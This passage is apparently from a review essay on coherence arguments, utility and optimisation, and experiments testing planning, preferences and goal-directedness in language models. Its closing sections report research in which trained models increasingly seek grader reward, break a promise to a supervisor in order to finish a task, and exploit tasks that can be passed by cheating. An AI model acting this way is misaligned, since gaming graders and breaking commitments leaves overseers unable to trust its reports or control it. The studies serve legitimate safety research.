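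The objection is much weaker if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples and 1 loaf on a day when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, spending $9. The next day the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $9 on 1 apple and 4 loaves. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost $6. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no utility function of the basket alone can explain both choices, because each basket would have to be better than the other.

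Afriat's theorem, which Andrews proposes using to test AI systems, gives the exact conditions under which choices from budgets fit some utility function of this restricted kind. One measure Andrews discusses is how far the budgets have to shrink before the contradiction disappears, which for this shopper is to two thirds of their size. But a shopper who enjoys buying whatever is expensive would make the same choices consistently, so the test depends on the assumption that only the basket matters.

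Banning every utility function that depends on more than the state of the world would be a mistake. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom everyone* argues that preferences about actions can provide useful safety properties. In its finance example, a trading program could value profit and also value never deceiving a client, even when deception would lead to a more profitable state.

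### Do incoherent agents lose out?

Many writers on AI risk have argued that advanced AI systems will behave like utility maximisers because they would otherwise suffer avoidable losses. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time it swaps a fruit for one it prefers. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and three pennies fewer. According to these "coherence arguments", a sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses, so we should expect it to maximise expected utility.

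Thornley objects that the theorems people cite don't establish this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and neither is Leonard Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Other results are about losses, but they concern only beliefs. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't, losing 10 cents either way. Making the two probabilities add up to 100% prevents this loss, but it doesn't restrict the forecaster's preferences.

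The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It shows that if an agent's policy doesn't maximise expected utility for any assignment of probabilities, some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function fits their preferences.

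A trader may seem able to exploit the gap. Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. The agent can keep A or give it up for a choice between B and A−. It has no preference between A and B, so it might give up A. It also has no preference between B and A−, so it might then choose A−. It would end up with the egg but without the dollar it could have kept.

However, the agent doesn't have to do this. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up A it has to take B. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming and it can plan ahead. Suppose the policy ruled out an option for being worse than A, and the only alternative was even worse. Then everything available after turning down A would have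 been worse than A, and an agent that planned ahead would have kept A.

Some defenders of coherence arguments say that by "coherence theorems" they meant any theorems relevant to whether agents are coherent. *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) quotes Thornley's response that such theorems exist but can't play the role the argument requires. Thornley and Shah agree on what the Complete Class Theorem shows given completeness and transitivity, so completeness is the main point in dispute.

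The penny trader argument can't establish transitivity alone either. An agent might prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but have a preference gap between X and Z. This violates transitivity without creating a cycle for the trader to exploit.

A better defence starts from rules for behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, an August 2026 post, sets out premises under which an agent must maximise expected utility. Two of them are that the agent's rule for choosing applies to every finite tree and that a small change in the odds can't make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable. Arguments of this kind usually also require an agent to choose in the rest of a tree as it would if the tree had started there.

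Thornley's policy breaks that last requirement. An agent that starts with a choice between B and A− may take either, but one that has already turned down A must take B. This isn't obviously a defect, because people often consider what they gave up to reach their present position, and here doing so protects the agent from a loss. The requirement is attractive for a machine with no memory, but one that remembers its past choices has no clear reason to meet it.

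Comments on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* also point out that even if we can model an agent that avoids losses as having precise probabilities and utilities, it doesn't follow that the agent should write them down and calculate with them. Any procedure that led to the same choices would do.

Critics have also found cases where maximising expected utility does not prevent inferior choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (April 2026) and the conference paper *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) use an unusual feature of Savage's theory, which allows an event with probability one half to consist of infinitely many parts that each have probability zero.

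Suppose someone improves a prize by 1 unit of utility in the first part, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. Only the first 100 parts gain 0.01 or more, and their total probability is zero, so the expected gain is less than 0.01. The same reasoning works for any other positive number, so the expected gain is zero. The improved prize is better everywhere in an event that may well happen, but its expected utility is no higher. This is a gap in the claim that Savage's axioms rule out inferior choices. The problem can't arise for an AI system choosing among finitely many possibilities.

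The most practical defence relies on how agents come about. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directedness. An agent that already cares about things has a reason to pursue them consistently. Training can exert a similar pressure. If it rewards results, a system that walks or trades in circles scores lower, and training will tend to remove that behaviour.

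In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study models that learn to predict sequences of actions and then act by predicting what would accompany a chosen goal. Acting this way has a structural flaw, which they call incoherence. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions with reinforcement learning reduces incoherence and increases the reward the model earns.

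This defence seems right, but it relies on facts about training that aren't part of any theorem about preferences. It also doesn't determine which goals training will produce. The fruit trader's victim can avoid being exploited by dropping any one of its three preferences, and each choice leaves it with a different favourite fruit.

There may even be reasons to leave gaps in a ranking. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use a complete ranking, because widely held ethical principles conflict. Suppose one principle ranks world B above world A, another ranks C above B, and another ranks A above C. Designers can break the cycle by leaving at least two of these pairs unranked. Leaving only A and C unranked isn't enough, because transitivity still puts C above A. A system that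 meets an unranked pair could do nothing, look for a better option or ask a person.

### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects utility maximisation with steering a system into a small set of states. It starts from the fact that an efficient code gives common things short descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If an outcome has probability P under some model, the best code for that model describes it in −log₂ P bits. These lengths needn't be whole numbers, because one can encode many outcomes together.

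Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. Dividing each number by 7 turns the numbers into probabilities.

| Utility | Probability in the model | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

Each code length is log₂ 7 minus the utility. Averaging over whatever outcomes an action may produce gives

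expected code length = log₂ 7 − expected utility

The first term on the right is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest expected description. The same steps work for any utility function on a finite set of outcomes. The model here describes a world in which good outcomes are common, rather than what the agent believes. The agent tries to make the real world's description short in a code based on that model.

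The expected code length is the entropy of the results plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), where p is the distribution of results that the action produces and q is the model. The entropy measures how unpredictable the results are. A reader of Wentworth's post noticed that its formula had p and q swapped and lacked two minus signs.

| What the action produces | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence | Expected length |
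|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome equally often | 1 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| The outcomes as often as in the model | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| The best outcome every time | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Wentworth's description of a utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like a particular model isn't true in general. In the table, producing the best outcome every time resembles the model less than copying the model's probabilities does, but it has a higher expected utility because it removes all the unpredictability.

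The description is correct when the agent can't change the entropy. For example, swapping the model's probabilities for the best and worst outcomes leaves the entropy at 1.38 but raises the divergence from 0 to 0.86, and the expected utility falls to 0.57. Wentworth also shows how to hold the entropy fixed by describing more of the world. If an agent can let either a coin toss or a die roll determine some result, we can suppose that both always happen and record both. The total entropy is then the same whichever the agent uses.

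The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a natural measure of optimisation. Doubling the utilities to 0, 2 and 4 changes the probabilities to 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, with code lengths of 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits. The agent's preferences stay the same, but moving from the worst outcome to the best now saves 4 bits instead of 2. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that these "bits" are just units of utility. Their own conditions for a measure later led back to rescaled expected utility.

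Utilities can't always be turned into probabilities when the set of outcomes is infinite. If an agent values each paperclip at 1 and can make any number of them, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have no finite total, so we can't scale them to sum to 1. With a limit of N paperclips, a world with n of them has a code length of almost exactly N + 1 − n bits. Raising the limit increases every code length without bound, but each extra paperclip still makes a world's code one bit shorter, so we can still compare two worlds by the difference in their code lengths.

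### Choosing well and ending up worse

An agent can maximise expected utility and still leave the world worse by its own ranking. Suppose Altair's agent assigns utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to states A, B, C and D. It starts in C and can stay there or pull a lever, which it believes has a 90% chance of leading to D and a 10% chance of leading to A. Pulling the lever has an expected utility of 2.7, compared with 2 for staying. But somebody has rewired the lever to lead to B, so pulling it, though correct given the agent's beliefs, moves the world to a state the agent ranks below C.

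Accurate beliefs don't guarantee improvement either. If the world is about to slide from C to A and the agent can only stop it at B, an agent that maximises expected utility will still end up in a worse state than it started in. Under Altair's basic definition, no optimisation has taken place, because the state has moved down the ordering. Yudkowsky's measure gives a more sensible result here, because an outcome as good as B was unlikely under a baseline in which A was nearly certain.

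One way to make the inclusion claim true is to rank gambles instead of states, as the ordering in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does, and to treat the agent's forecast as the thing that changes. Before the agent considers the lever, it forecasts C for certain, which is worth 2. After it decides to pull the lever, it forecasts a gamble worth 2.7. If doing nothing is an option, a utility maximiser's decision never lowers the value of its forecast.

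Utility maximisers fit the broad sense of optimisation, but the state that improves is a forecast inside the agent. In the lever case, the forecast improves while the world gets worse. The ordering of A to E is also not enough to rank forecasts, which is why Altair considers utility functions necessary for agents but not for optimisation in general. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection, for example, requires comparing uncertain results.

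A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that the line was so clear. If a ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, we could treat those frequencies as something like utilities. But the reader saw that it would be circular to derive utilities from the ball's behaviour and then use them to measure how well the ball optimised.

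Altair's and Flint's definitions require success, or at least a tendency towards it. Expected utility theory and MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness require only the right choice. The two kinds of definition lead to different predictions about what an agent will do when it learns something. Alice, for example, keeps pressing a button that destroys paintings she loves, because she believes that it creates them. If we judged her by results, we would expect her to continue after learning what the button does, but if we judged her by her choices and beliefs, we would expect her to stop. The second prediction is better, but someone who has to protect the paintings before she learns the truth needs to know the results of her actions.

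### Doubts about the agent model

Expected utility theory treats an agent's beliefs and values as separate, so that either could change while the other stayed the same. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith calls a system "clean" if its goals are separate from the mechanisms that pursue them. A "messy" system pursues goals through a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, in which goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in between, and that AI systems may be too.

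Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse than Fred, because his compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. If goals and abilities were separate, he would do it just as well. But it might not be possible to change Bob's goal without also changing how he notices and reacts to things.

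Training can favour messiness, just as a bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith doesn't find this especially reassuring, since humans are messy and still seek power. But messiness weakens predictions that assume an AI system will pursue a single goal consistently in unfamiliar situations.

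Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes general AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or developing another service. People could have very capable AI through such services without building a single system that pursues long-term goals of its own.

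Drexler also argues that a system made of utility maximisers needn't be a utility maximiser itself. Suppose three services vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but two services prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences are circular, so no utility function over the plans fits them. Andrews similarly suggests that researchers test language models for consistency within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, and not across several.

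The services model is a good reason not to treat every capable AI system as a single maximiser, but it is less convincing as a prediction that agents won't appear. Someone with services for planning, prediction and carrying out tasks can connect them in a loop and give the loop a goal, and the result may steer the world much as a single agent would.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) keeps the idea of an agent but questions its separation from the world. In the usual model, an agent is like a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is never in danger from anything in the game. The paper considers agents that are part of the world they act on. A robot is smaller than its surroundings, so it can't contain a complete model of them. It can also damage or rewrite itself, and its model of the world has to include the robot itself and the decision it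 is still making.

This last difficulty directly affects the expected utility calculation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the agent already has a list of gambles to compare. An embedded agent has to work out what would follow from each action, including those it won't take. Suppose a program that can reason about its own code has to choose between $5 and $10. If it proves that it will take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. The program may then take the $5 because of that statement, which makes its proof correct.

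Flint's definition avoids this problem because it describes the agent and its surroundings as one system and doesn't need a list of possible actions. The definition can therefore classify the program by where the program tends to end up, but it can't explain why taking the $5 was a mistake.

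## Tests for search and stable preferences in trained models

We can see what a gradient descent program does by reading its code. But a trained network is a long list of numbers that no programmer chose, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it searches, has consistent preferences or steers towards particular states.

### Early evidence of optimisation inside networks

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) proposed as an explanation that the network's layers can themselves carry out steps of gradient descent.

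Suppose the input pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the network has to predict the partner of 3. It could look for a number w that multiplies each input to give its partner. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives w = η(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2, w is 2 and the prediction is 6.

This prediction is a sum over the examples, with each example's output weighted in proportion to the product of its input and the new input. A simplified version of the transformer's attention mechanism calculates this kind of sum. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems, and the models' predictions nearly matched those of gradient descent. This is numerical optimisation inside a trained model, but it improves a single estimate and doesn't compare plans.

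Jenner and colleagues looked for something closer to planning in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero can choose strong moves without the program's usual search. They found that it represents its best move two turns ahead, and that disrupting this information makes its choice of current move worse. The network therefore uses information about a future move, but this doesn't show that it compares different lines of play.

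### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it runs three rounds of internal calculation before each move.

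Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which direction.

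A powerful probe might solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. These probes had only 160 parameters each, and they did far better than similar probes given only the board. Much of the information about future moves therefore came from the network's calculations.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. If the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its extra computation made the predicted routes more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

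In the most important test, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

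| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Random change | Route for a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent generates plans and acts on them. The evidence that it scores these plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the agent seems to abandon a blocked route or assign a box to a different target. The interventions kept suppressing the short route, so they don't show whether the agent would have rejected the longer one if it could have compared the two. A direct test of scoring would leave both routes in place and change only how good one of them appears to the network.

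The agent probably does search, but the study doesn't identify an objective inside it, and Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to have one. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Language models that plan a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write a rhyming second line. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

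The model therefore had more than one candidate ending, and the one it chose shaped the words leading up to it. This is closer to search than the chess result is, but it isn't clear that the model scored the candidates by how good a line each would allow. It might simply have activated both words as rhymes and used the more strongly associated one.

A correct rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, solved the same task by improvising, with no sign of a planned ending. The paper also reports that models already planned on some tasks before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, but less effectively than they did afterwards. The tuning therefore seems to have refined an existing ability.

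*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates the information a model contains from the information it uses. The distinction matters for rhymes because "grab it" already makes "rabbit" a likely ending. A probe might predict the word from traces of the first line, even if the model hasn't selected an ending. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the second line changes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines how far ahead models plan and whether they keep track of alternative continuations. Only the second question is about comparing options, which the definition of search requires.

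Language models can also search in the text they write before answering. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct its mistakes. Options that a model proposes and rejects in writing are much easier to find than options in its internal activity. But the written options are evidence of search only if the written reasoning determines the answer.

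### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the preferences of language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

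Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with a normal distribution. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers found the means and variances that best fitted some of the choices, then used them to predict others.

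The fit improved as models became larger. Among the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% if the winner of each pair were picked at random. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is evidence that their preferences follow expected utility and not just a consistent ranking.

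We can always construct a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour if the function may depend on the agent's whole history. This result isn't trivial in that way, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance. The 500 outcomes form nearly 125,000 pairs, so two numbers for each outcome could easily have failed to predict the choices.

They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Such questions are a better test of whether models use their preferences, but the answers are still only statements about hypothetical choices.

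Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny this preference when asked directly. They argue that value systems have emerged in these models and that developers should control them. They tested one way to do this by training a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

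### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and wording, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. These checks rule out some superficial explanations, but the questions still offer the same outcomes and require the model to choose one.

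*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeats the comparison of countries, both with and without a neutral answer. Without one, the model ranked countries unequally, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The paper concludes that models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format rather than revealing stable preferences.

However, forcing a model to choose does not necessarily create a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express indifference by always picking "A" or always picking "B", and they averaged over both orders of the options, which made such pairs count as ties. But a forced choice can make a weak preference look strong, because a model with only a slight leaning might pick the same option every time when it has to choose, yet call the two equal when it is allowed to.

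Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves, writing weaker and stronger versions of each statement they took from *Utility Engineering* to form a seven-step ladder. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every step with 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model prefers a statement to some alternative, it should be at least as likely to prefer a stronger version to the same alternative.

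When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, their choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with outside statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went down. That share ranged from 10.1% for a model without instruction tuning to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

This test fails a whole sequence over a small reversal, such as a model choosing the fourth step 10 times out of 20 and the fifth step 9 times. Yet it passes a model that ignores the strength of the statement and always gives the same answer. This leniency may have helped Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, it had the highest score, but only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model. The ladders were also written with Opus 4.6.

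Ajayi and colleagues found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A statement's position on its ladder still helped predict new choices for about 95% of ladders. The models therefore seem to have real but imprecise preferences. A utility function describes the general direction of these preferences well, but small differences in utility may not mean much.

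### Do the preferences guide action?

A model could answer questions about outcomes consistently without acting to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering seven models outcomes that the models had ranked high or low. The researchers first repeated the utility fitting for religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the models' held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

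Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

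If the models worked harder for what they preferred, the entries with high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, not counting ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays raised the win rate.

The judges could detect better work when it was present. The table shows how often they preferred the entry with each change to the prompt.

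| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The last row makes it less likely that the models ignored the promised outcomes. But a good translator would work equally carefully for two charities while preferring one of them, and developers train language models to be helpful whatever the task. The experiment shows that these preferences don't act as incentives for better writing, but they could still affect what models do in other ways.

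Zhou and Ackerman describe a related study by Slama and colleagues (2026) that did find some effects. Models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. So preferences may influence which options a model chooses but have little influence on how hard it works.

Other researchers have tried to infer models' preferences from their choices in more realistic situations. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general statements of preference with their answers to detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that this comparison didn't really test revealed preferences, and instead has models choose between real-world tasks. It also cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

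*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten established tests from economics and adds five new ones, covering choices about other people and the environment. In one test, a model can contribute tokens that retire EU emission permits.

### Measuring goal-directedness in a policy

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness from a system's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation, instead of asking what it prefers. To predict these actions from a utility function, they use a family of imperfect maximisers. For a single decision, an action with expected utility u gets a probability proportional to e^(βu). If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The score is the average advantage over random guessing, at whichever β predicts the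 policy best:

score = highest average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of actions)]

In the earlier example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is then ln 2, which makes e^β equal to 2 and e^(−β) equal to ½, so the probability of going towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½), or 80%. For several decisions in a row, the calculation works backwards from the last one, so each action's value accounts for what the imperfect maximiser would do next.

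MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by adding goal squares, the best policy's score also fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal.

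When the researchers let a neural network search for the utility function that best explained the policy, the score stayed higher on the easier tasks. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if those were its only goals. The measure had found a narrower goal than the one the policy was designed for, so it can give evidence of goal-directedness without identifying the right goal.

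The result also depends on what the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. A system may also score misleadingly low if it pursues something the researchers didn't think to include.

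Low scores can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's abilities separately, then tests how fully it uses them in a larger task. By this measure, a model that completes 50% of some tasks when its abilities should let it complete 80% is less goal-directed than a weaker model that completes 50% and could not complete more. The paper tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and finds that most of the models are not fully goal-directed.

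*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by changing its environment and probing its internal activity. The agent still pursued its goal after changes that left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The probes tested whether information about the goal was present before and after the model reasoned, but its presence doesn't show that the model uses it.

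### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Language models present a problem similar to that of the robot whose training mazes all had red doors. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by changing models' beliefs. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one programming style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming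 tasks and compared the styles they used.

They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise that as a test, and one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. They also had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

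To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader over the users on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its role less well than the others.

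They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. There was much less change in the control conflicts, which were between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

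| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as after seeing the ones about rewarding task completion. Most of the difference therefore came from the documents about rewarding honesty, which made it keep its promise even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. A test in which the model had to falsify a report gave a similar result.

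The method also detected a change in models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. On one measure of programming style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues' evidence about how this tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs, but this less easily explains why the early and late versions differed, since both received the same documents. The researchers found no other explanation that fully accounted for the difference. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

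### What each kind of test can establish

The search definition concerns how a model works inside, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model meets it. A table that stored the Sokoban agent's move for every position would play exactly as the agent does, but it would contain no planned route to alter. Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening on a network's internals. To establish search in full, they have to change the options, their scores and the final choice separately. The studies of Sokoban and rhymes did this only in part.

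Choice data are evidence about whether a model meets the utility definition, which a clerk following a rule book could meet without searching. Conversely, a model might search thoroughly every time but use a different criterion whenever someone rewords the question. It would meet the search definition each time without having a stable utility function.

Perturbing the environment tests for steering. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during play, their agent revised its plans, which is the kind of recovery that Flint's definition requires. Recovery doesn't prove that a system searches, since a thermostat would recover from an open window without searching. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study made choices that fitted a utility function very well, but their writing did nothing to make the preferred outcomes more likely.

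If an agent has false beliefs, as Alice did about her button, a tester who changes only its surroundings could mistake its goal. The o3 experiment avoids this mistake by changing what the model believes and observing which way its behaviour shifts. It doesn't show whether the model compares options or follows a learned habit of pleasing graders.

Examining a model's internals can help answer that question. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity distinguishes easier-to-cheat tasks from harder ones. Suppressing the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model uses that representation. To show that it searches for whatever the grader will reward, researchers would have to find the options it considers and change how it scores them.
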